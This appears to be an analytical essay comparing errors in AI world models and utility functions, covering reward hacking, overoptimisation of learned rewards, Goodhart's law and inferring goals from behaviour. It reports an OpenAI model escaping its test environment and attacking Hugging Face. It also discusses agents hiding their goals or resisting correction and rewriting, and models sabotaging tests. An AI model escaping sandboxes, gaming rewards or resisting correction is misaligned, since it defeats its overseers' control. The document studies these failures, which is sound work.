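Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result, since quality may rise and then fall, but may also rise for every N, fall for every N, or fall and then rise. If there is a peak, developers can find the best N from a sample of answers whose true quality they know.

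Khalaf and colleagues also test a softer rule that picks one of the N answers at random, favouring those with higher scores. In a simulation where only the top 5% of scores were misleading, a well-tuned version raised average true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. Tuning this rule also requires some true scores.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case the loss from best-of-N is at least about 0.17 · √N · ε, where ε measures the scorer's average error on ordinary answers. This is possible because the average error can be low even when the error on a rare answer is large. If an answer turns up about 3 times in every N attempts, the scorer can greatly overrate it with little effect on ε, yet a sample of N answers will contain it about 95% of the time. The same ε therefore allows a larger loss as N grows.

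In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the curve on three sets of problems with checkable answers. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote N answers per question, with N up to 512. As a remedy, they trained a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

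| Problems | Scorer alone | Scorer with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

With the scorer alone, accuracy rose and then fell on all three sets, and on BigBench-Hard the extra search eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. The penalty prevented most of the decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the scorer and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the scorer's high marks there were mostly errors.

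The results are limited because the language model is small and part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the scorer ranked highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A penalty that favours the usual format would help even if it detected nothing about the reasoning. The penalty network also worked less well when it was too accurate, because it then reproduced the features of unusual answers as well and no longer singled them out.

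Pessimism can also be too strong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a rule that keeps the chosen answers statistically close to the model's usual ones. This stops performance from falling as N grows, but Yu and colleagues note that the rule has difficulty beating standard best-of-N when N is well chosen, because it penalises all unusual answers, including the better ones.

### When more computation helps

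Extra computation reduces error when it replaces a rough estimate with a better one, as when a planner with an accurate model follows plan A to step 8. If it only adds candidates to be ranked by the same flawed score, errors in that score become more likely to affect the choice. Deeper search in a game tree does both, since each level brings the estimates closer to the end of the game and multiplies their number. In the example with two moves per position, the estimates were equally unreliable at every level, so only their growing number mattered. A search that reached the end of that game would need no estimates and so would make no mistakes.

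Nguyen and Ramanujan advise developers to plot decision quality against the amount of search before relying on a system. The plot requires a trustworthy measure of the true result, and it covers only the amounts of search that somebody has tried. If 1 answer in 1,000 is worthless but scores highest, a developer who tests best-of-N up to N = 16 will see steady improvement and no sign of the decline at larger N.

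Errors in the world model and the utility function can also do more harm when the agent has more computation. An agent with little computation may behave well partly because it never finds the plans that its model or utility function badly overrates. It can start to choose those plans when its developers give it more computation and change nothing else.

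## Errors in the utility function, and how their cost compares

The standard bounds allow a larger loss from an error in the world model than from an error of the same size in the utility function. They therefore don't explain why people who worry about AI risk often regard a wrong utility function as more dangerous.

### Errors of the same size

Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma covers both kinds of error. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest error in the reward for any single step. As before, δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. A policy's predicted and real values then differ by at most

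1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

If the transition model is exact, this reduces to ε/(1 − γ), the error per step multiplied by the effective horizon. The table gives the largest possible error in value.

| Effective horizon | Reward error of 0.01 | Transition error of 0.01 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 333 | 3.3 | 256 | 257 |

An error in the reward affects only the step where it occurs, so errors of 0.01 per step add up to 1 over 100 steps. An error in the transition model can also affect the value of every later step, as in the earlier example of a 1% chance per step of falling permanently into a worthless state. To keep the error in value down to 1 over 100 steps, the transition error δ would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

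The two units are not fully comparable, though, because one is a share of the reward range and the other is a probability. A reward function can be numerically far from the true one and do no harm. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding the same amount to every reward also preserves the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out for a proxy, which is a reward function that an agent optimises in place of the true one. Probabilities can't be rescaled in this way, although some transition errors, such as predicting the wrong colour for a sheep, are harmless for other reasons.

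The bound for transitions also assumes that the agent never recovers. Suppose an agent in the worthless state has a 10% chance per step of getting back. At a horizon of 100, a model that misses the 1% chance of falling in is then wrong by about 8, not 50. Realistic reward errors, meanwhile, are often much larger than 1%. If a designer leaves something out of the utility function, the error is as large as the value of what was left out. The argument that utility errors are worse therefore has to rest on the kinds of mistake designers make and how optimisation responds to them, rather than on the size of errors under uniform bounds.

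### Small errors that cost everything

When real rewards are rare, even a small reward error can make an agent lose all the reward it could have earned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a world with a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which is only a means. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, but an agent that goes for it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. The agent stays at the instrumental goal because M/20 at every step is more than the average reward per step from pursuing the terminal goal.

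A similar mistake could stop the Minecraft agent from mining. Suppose a diamond tool takes 1,000 steps to make and is worth 1, but the utility function also mistakenly gives 0.05 per step for holding an iron pickaxe. Ignoring discounting, holding the pickaxe for 1,000 steps scores 50, so the agent has no reason to risk it underground. The error stays within the bound, but the bound is fifty times the best plan's true value. A world model could cause the same behaviour by predicting a 5% chance per step that a diamond tool appears in an idle player's inventory.

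A utility function can be accurate on typical behaviour and still mislead optimisation. In most recorded games, players who hold an iron pickaxe are on their way to diamonds, so holding one correlates with success. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this kind of correlation to define reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The correlation can fail because it describes only the base policy's behaviour, which optimisation changes.

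### Attributes left out

Designers can't list everything people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with a set of attributes, each of which a person wants more of. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy. If the state of the world settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because keeping it any higher would use resources that could raise an attribute the proxy counts.

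The result may still be acceptable. A second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Take any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or below, provided that two conditions hold:

1. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
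2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee. It tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or becomes harder to increase as it grows.

An example with two attributes, a and b, shows the mechanism. Suppose the person's utility is a + b and the resource limit is eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2. The best possible state is a = b = 0, with a utility of 0. If the proxy counts only a, the robot lowers b to free resources for a. Lowering b to −2 allows a to reach 0.62, for a utility of −1.4. Lowering b to −10 allows a to reach 0.69, for a utility of −9.3. Raising a by that last 0.07 requires lowering b by 8, but the robot does it because the proxy omits b, and it continues until b can't fall any further.

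In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy counts only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may total at most 100. As the system optimises its proxy, utility first rises and then falls. If the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, utility is 16. They end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which gives a utility of 14.1, whereas 5 of each would give 20. The loss is modest because the squares of negative values also count towards the limit, so the omitted attributes stop at zero. The loss from omitting an attribute therefore depends heavily on how far that attribute can fall.

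An omission in the world model can have the same effect as one in the utility function. Suppose the utility function counts community well-being, but the world model predicts that no recommendation affects it. Well-being then adds the same amount to every plan's score, and the planner ranks plans exactly as if the designer had left it out. If raising revenue actually reduces well-being, the planner will sacrifice well-being just as thoroughly, at least until the agent observes the decline and corrects its model.

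Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the robot keep every attribute that the proxy omits at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But this requires a better world model, because the robot would have to predict its effects on things that nobody has named. The second is for a person to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals.

### Hackable reward functions

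In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one, although it does rank a clean attic above a clean kitchen, which the owner values equally.

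This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with 90% probability is worth 0.9 under both the proxy and the owner's values. A policy that always cleans the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's values, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same value.

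*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extended this theorem to transition models, so hackability is no reason to think utility errors are worse than errors in the transition model. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy might be safe in an approximate sense or under limited optimisation. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

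### Overoptimising a learned reward

The reward models used to improve language models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against such a reward model. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, then optimised language models against the proxies.

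The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on such things as the size of the proxy and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

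More data and larger proxies raised the gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more, since models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. With such noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly, as in the earlier example of equally noisy plans. The proxies' errors must therefore have had a different distribution or depended on the kind of answer.

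The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted results from methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar curve when the reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. On difficult medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

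A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that optimisation systematically pushes a policy toward behaviour whose faults the proxy cannot detect. This is too strong as a general rule, because under Khalaf and colleagues' theorem true quality can keep rising even with an imperfect proxy. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), each round of retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation, though the gains began to level off after three rounds.

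Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the original, its average gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

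where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by the data rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noise-free labels, the highest true score followed the square root of log M closely, though for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted almost as well.

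The theory predicts that true reward levels off rather than declines. Its proxy is the average true reward given the data, the same kind of estimate that shrinkage produces when the prior is right, so raising the proxy score never lowers true reward on average. Real reward models lack this property, which would explain why their curves turn down. Learned world models can produce a similar curve. In Kieto's battle game, the real win rate rose and then collapsed as the policy trained inside the model. A rise followed by a fall is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward model or the world model is at fault.

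### Approximation or generalisation

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on LessWrong, Eli Tyre asks AI alignment researcher John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that a slight error is fine. In his view, Goodhart's law concerns "generalization, not approximation", and an approximation causes no trouble as long as it is accurate everywhere. He worries that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. He gives an example from everyday life, in which the queues at a theme park may take up 95% of the visit but only about 30% of his memory of it.

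If an approximation differs from true utility by at most C for every option, an agent that maximises the approximation loses at most 2C in true utility, however many options it compares. The same reasoning limits a planner's loss to twice its error in value.

Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20, he decided to maximise the pages he read per day, and predictably drifted toward lighter, faster books. He thinks the metric imperfectly captured what he cared about, and he wouldn't describe it as failing to generalise to an "edge case domain" of easy books. Wentworth doesn't respond to the example directly.

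Suppose Tyre could read 30 pages a day of a serious book, worth 1 per page, or 100 pages of a light one, worth 0.1 per page. Page count gives the right value for the serious book, 30, but gives 100 for the light book, which is really worth 10. The metric was therefore inaccurate for some options, which is consistent with Wentworth's condition. The example does show that those options can be familiar ones. Page count probably tracked value well while Tyre chose books for other reasons, and stopped doing so once Tyre chose by page count. In the statistical sense, this is a failure to generalise from one set of choices to another, even though the books were all familiar. The disagreement is mostly about what the word "generalization" covers. Tyre accepts the practical point that the danger lies where an approximation is far from the truth.

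Accuracy everywhere is sufficient but not necessary. Wentworth allows larger errors where both the approximation and the true utility are very low, since an agent will avoid those options anyway. Large errors can also be harmless if their tails are light enough, as in Kwa and colleagues' results. One commenter objects that the proxy in such results is true utility plus a well-behaved error, whereas a badly specified proxy may be almost unrelated to true utility outside familiar situations.

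Wentworth's condition also protects a planner with a flawed world model, if the model predicts the value of every policy accurately. But designers check models step by step, and accuracy at each step is a much better guarantee of accuracy over a whole plan for rewards than for transitions. At a horizon of 100, an agent whose reward function is within 1% at every step loses at most 2 out of 100. An agent whose transition model is within 1% everywhere can lose as much as 99.5. The condition is therefore harder for a world model to meet, because an error that seems slight at one step can be large over a long plan.

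### When better predictions make the outcome worse

A utility error does have one property that a world-model error lacks. Improving the world model can make it more costly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper contrasts this agent with an uninformed policy, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. That robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

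Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 possible outcomes is acceptable, but that 90% of uninformed policies lead to an acceptable one because they change so little. In this model, if the proxy contains no information about what people want, an agent's ignorance of its environment protects them from the error in the utility function. An agent that knows its environment perfectly reaches an acceptable outcome 0.1% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that knows nothing about it.

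Marklund and colleagues then give a lower bound on the information the proxy would need for a fully informed agent to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits it takes to identify an acceptable outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. This second factor arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to rank enough of them to cover the possibilities.

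Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement for a coding agent is millions or billions of terabytes. This estimate seems too high, because it multiplies by the information needed to describe one particular outcome in full, while the theorem requires only enough to find some acceptable outcome. In the example above, with an average value of 0.5 as the safety threshold and p at one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare or particular outcomes are much harder to attain. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of similar ones. A second version lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

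Some optimisation can still be worthwhile. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if uninformed policies differ in real value, then however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy that improves on the best uninformed policy when the agent optimises it weakly enough. In practice, developers weaken optimisation by keeping a policy close to its starting point or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on what the agent learns about its environment. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

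Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a different baseline, the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent, so a catastrophe means that the agent undoes benefits people already had. An agent with a thoroughly wrong world model is unlikely to be catastrophic, because it can't carry out any plan that needs accurate predictions. But an agent whose model is accurate except about one important consequence, such as the effect of its recommendations on a community, is competent enough to do great damage, and may do so even if its utility function is correct.

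## Whether the resulting behaviour amounts to a different goal

Suppose an agent fetches drinking water for a village with two wells. The north well is clean and the south well is poisoned, but the agent believes the reverse, so it draws water from the south well every morning. An observer who assumes that the agent knows which well is which would conclude that it wants to poison the village. This apparent goal is the agent's as-if utility, a utility function that would explain its behaviour if its beliefs were correct. If somebody tells the agent the truth, it switches to the north well. Its as-if utility has then reversed, although its actual utility function hasn't changed.

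Every agent has an as-if utility, however badly it behaves. For any policy π that picks one action in each state, define the reward

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

If a reward function gives the highest reward to whatever action the agent's policy chooses, that policy is optimal under any transition model. This reward accounts for everything the agent does, whereas recasting model exploitation as reward hacking covers only one pair of policies at a time. But it only lists the agent's actions, so an observer can't use it to predict anything they didn't already know. The fact that some utility function would make a bad action optimal is therefore not evidence that the agent has a wrong goal.

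### What behaviour alone can't settle

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows the true transition model and what a person does in every state. The observer wants to split the person's policy into a reward function and a decision procedure that turns rewards into actions. The decision procedure includes any source of error, such as false beliefs, weak planning and biases.

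Any reward function fits any policy a person might follow, because their decision procedure could ignore the reward and produce that policy. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows what they would do in every situation. If the observer picks one of the fitting reward functions and maximises it, the loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

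A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Here are four explanations of the water-fetching agent's behaviour:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Clean water | Plans well, but has the wells the wrong way round |
| To take exactly the actions it takes | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |
| To avoid clean water | Has the wells the wrong way round and picks the plan that looks worst |

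Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward function and the decision procedure together. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The two middle explanations contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. The last explanation only adds two minus signs to the first, so it is about as short, and simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

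These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

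The argument concerns observers who see only behaviour. The developers of an agent built to Cannell's recipe could also read the code of its utility function and inspect the concept it counts. This would be much harder with a trained network that has no separate utility function.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

An observer who is willing to make assumptions can weigh goals and beliefs together using Bayes' rule:

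P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) · P(beliefs) · P(actions | goal, beliefs)

Suppose the observer thinks that 99% of agents want clean water and 1% want poison, and that 10% of each group confuse the clean well with the poisoned one. The agent goes to the poisoned well. Either it wants clean water and is mistaken (0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099), or it wants poison and knows which well is which (0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009). The observer should therefore be about 92% confident that the agent is mistaken.

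*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of this formula in which beliefs change over time, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows the true state of the world. If the observer made that assumption at the wells, they would have to conclude that the agent wants poison.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this kind of inference to a simulated person looking for somewhere to eat. The person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route. The model infers a strong liking for noodles if it assumes the person believed the noodle shop was open, but if it assumes they knew it was closed, the walk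 is no evidence about whether they like noodles.

When 40 people wrote their own explanations of the route, their three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the model's. In another experiment, the simulated person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. These comparisons show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct, because nobody could check the simulated person's preferences. The method also allows the person to be wrong about whether a shop is open, but assumes that they update beliefs by Bayes' rule and understand how their actions affect the world, such as what happens when they walk north.

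*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses errors of the second kind. Its method starts with tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and looks for a transition model under which the person's actions would be close to optimal. It then takes that model as what the person believes and uses it to infer what they want in new tasks.

One known task isn't enough to work out what a person believes about the dynamics. If they are trying to reach a flag, anything they do can be explained by supposing they believe every action leads straight to it. Adding tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to account for the person's behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person's beliefs resemble the real dynamics, which helped when the assumption was true.

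In a simulated navigation task, an inference method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to learn the user's rewards when those beliefs were wrong. The same method learned the rewards accurately when given the user's beliefs, as inferred from known tasks. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The players kept crashing, as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. The researchers' program worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft and chose the action that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried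 out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The result assumes that the player's beliefs stay fixed, that the player acts almost optimally given those beliefs, and that the observer knows the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that players may instead know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much computation. The method would infer the same beliefs in both cases, so it can't always tell an error in the world model apart from a limitation of the planner.

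### Tests of a different goal

Three kinds of evidence could help show that an agent has a different goal, provided the observer has settled what competent planning looks like.

One test is whether a compact utility function predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations. The observer must fix the decision procedure beforehand, because otherwise the most compact utility function belongs to an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Suppose the water-fetching agent visits 20 villages, each with one clean and one poisoned well. If it has mixed up a single pair of wells, "wants clean water" correctly predicts 19 of its choices and "wants poison" predicts only one. But if it believes that cloudy water is safe and clear water is poisonous, when the reverse is true, it will choose poison in all 20 villages. A single error in a world model can therefore produce behaviour that a simple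 wrong goal predicts perfectly, if the error affects every choice.

Correct information can distinguish these cases if the agent believes it. An agent that learns the truth about cloudy water should change wells if it wants clean water and carry on if it wants poison. But a mistaken agent may ignore a warning. Suppose the chance of this is 5% in the earlier calculation. If the agent returns to the poisoned well after a warning, the probability that it wants poison rises from 8% to only about 65%. Repeating the warning may add little, because some wrong beliefs persist however much data the agent receives.

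*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post from August 2026, proposes a similar test for a real system that broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The post describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test of hacking skill. To find out whether the model knew that OpenAI didn't want this, the post suggests telling it that researchers will closely monitor its progress. If the model then attacked less often, that would be evidence against the idea that it thought OpenAI approved. If it attacked just as often, it might not have known that OpenAI disapproved, or might not have cared.

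An agent may also act to protect its goal. If it wants clean water, it gains from having its beliefs corrected, and has reason to test the wells itself if testing is easy. But an agent that wants poison would lose if somebody rewrote its utility function, so if it can foresee this, it has reason to hide what it wants or to resist. Resistance doesn't prove that an agent has a different goal either. The Minecraft agent that expects a chest to double its tools may predict that an hour of repairs would lose it thousands of pickaxes, and try to prevent the repairs for the sake of the goal it was given.

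By these standards, none of the experiments with learned world models establishes that the agent had a different goal, although the consistent avoidance of fights in Kieto's battle game comes closest.

### Trying and succeeding

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano builds a similar distinction into his definition of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples, wrongly believing its employer prefers them to oranges, is still aligned because it is trying to do what the employer wants. An assistant that fails to foresee a bad side effect is aligned too, and more knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

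On this definition, the mistaken water-fetching agent is aligned with the villagers. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what an AI's motives are. He warns against equating them with the training objective. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but he thinks it would be wrong to say humans are motivated to maximise it.

The villagers drink the same water whether the agent is mistaken or malicious, and Christiano doesn't deny this. He separates the two problems because he thinks getting an AI to try to do the right thing is more urgent and probably needs different techniques. The remedies also differ, since an accurate map of the wells would correct the mistaken agent but make the malicious one more effective. The distinction is less useful when a single mistake is irreversible, because the correction comes too late.

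An agent may not need a consistent goal to do great harm. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* reports AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this rule, an AI with 20 times a person's capability could apply only a tenth of it coherently and still be twice as effective as a person who applied all of theirs.

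### Consistent and inconsistent errors

It is easier to measure whether an AI makes the same mistake every time than whether it is trying to do the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

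The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, questions about AI risk, and SWE-bench, where models fix problems in real software and automated tests check the fixes. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

| Change | Effect on variance's share of the error |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose |
| Larger Qwen3 model, easy questions | Fell |
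| Larger Qwen3 model, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose |
| Larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging several answers | Fell |

Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, which could explain the first row. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-median reasoning had a higher share of variance than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues instead that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models.

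In the experiment closest to the dispute between Cannell and TekhneMakre, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Networks of different sizes learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, and each then followed its own predictions. Variance's share of the error grew during a run. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

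This is some evidence that approximation errors need not add up to a wrong objective. But the networks only copied steps and did not search for the plan with the highest predicted score, so the experiment leaves out the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse. The training examples also all came from a program pursuing the right objective.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argues that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it doesn't show whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. He also points out that the results on model size are mixed, since the share of error due to variance fell with size for Google's Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions. His main objection is that a highly capable system that rarely errs could score as very incoherent on the paper's measure.

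The arithmetic supports him. If a model fails one of SWE-bench's automatic tests in a share p of its runs, its error on that test is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore 1 − p. If the model improves from failing half its runs to failing a tenth, its incoherence on that test rises from 50% to 90%. A model that sabotaged the test in one run out of a hundred would be 99% incoherent, even if every act of sabotage served the same purpose.

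One of the paper's researchers replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing, especially the accompanying blog post, overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that if AI systems become competent before they acquire the right goals, their failures should be consistent, so a high share of variance is at least weak evidence against that scenario.

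Consistency still isn't the same as having a goal. The mistaken water-fetching agent has the right goal, but it goes to the same well every day, so its error is pure bias. A commenter on RobertM's post notes that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so an agent can also act inconsistently while pursuing a goal. The measure also holds one trained model fixed, so agents that each repeated a different random flaw would all show bias, even if the group as a whole favoured no particular outcome.

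Hägele and colleagues split bias further into a model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful error of the second kind. They worry that this second error would come to dominate in more capable models trained on a wrong objective, because greater capability reduces variance and the first kind of error but does not correct the objective.

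## Which errors experience corrects

An agent that acts on a false belief about the world often gets results it didn't predict, and it can learn from them. A wrong goal may produce no such surprises, because the agent can predict everything correctly and still achieve the wrong thing. If this difference holds in general, experience should reduce the errors in an agent's world model but not those in its utility function. Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

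He writes that questions about what the environment is like have something close to a single answer, and that even a simple training process pushes a system toward it. If an agent has a wrong belief or a faulty way of updating its beliefs, "reality hits back" at the resulting predictions. But an agent could consistently hold any of an unlimited number of utility functions, and nothing in the environment determines which one its designers meant. If a goal matches what they want in every case they test but differs elsewhere, the tests produce no error signal.

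Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, which optimised people only for reproductive fitness. Their general ability to model the world later let them land on the Moon, but they also invented contraception. He concludes that an AI's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. Evolution is a single case and differs from machine learning in many ways, but the proposed mechanism is easy to examine in a learning agent.

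### How a wrong prediction repairs the model

A typical world model assigns a probability to each thing that could happen next. Its loss on an observation is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to what happened. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss.

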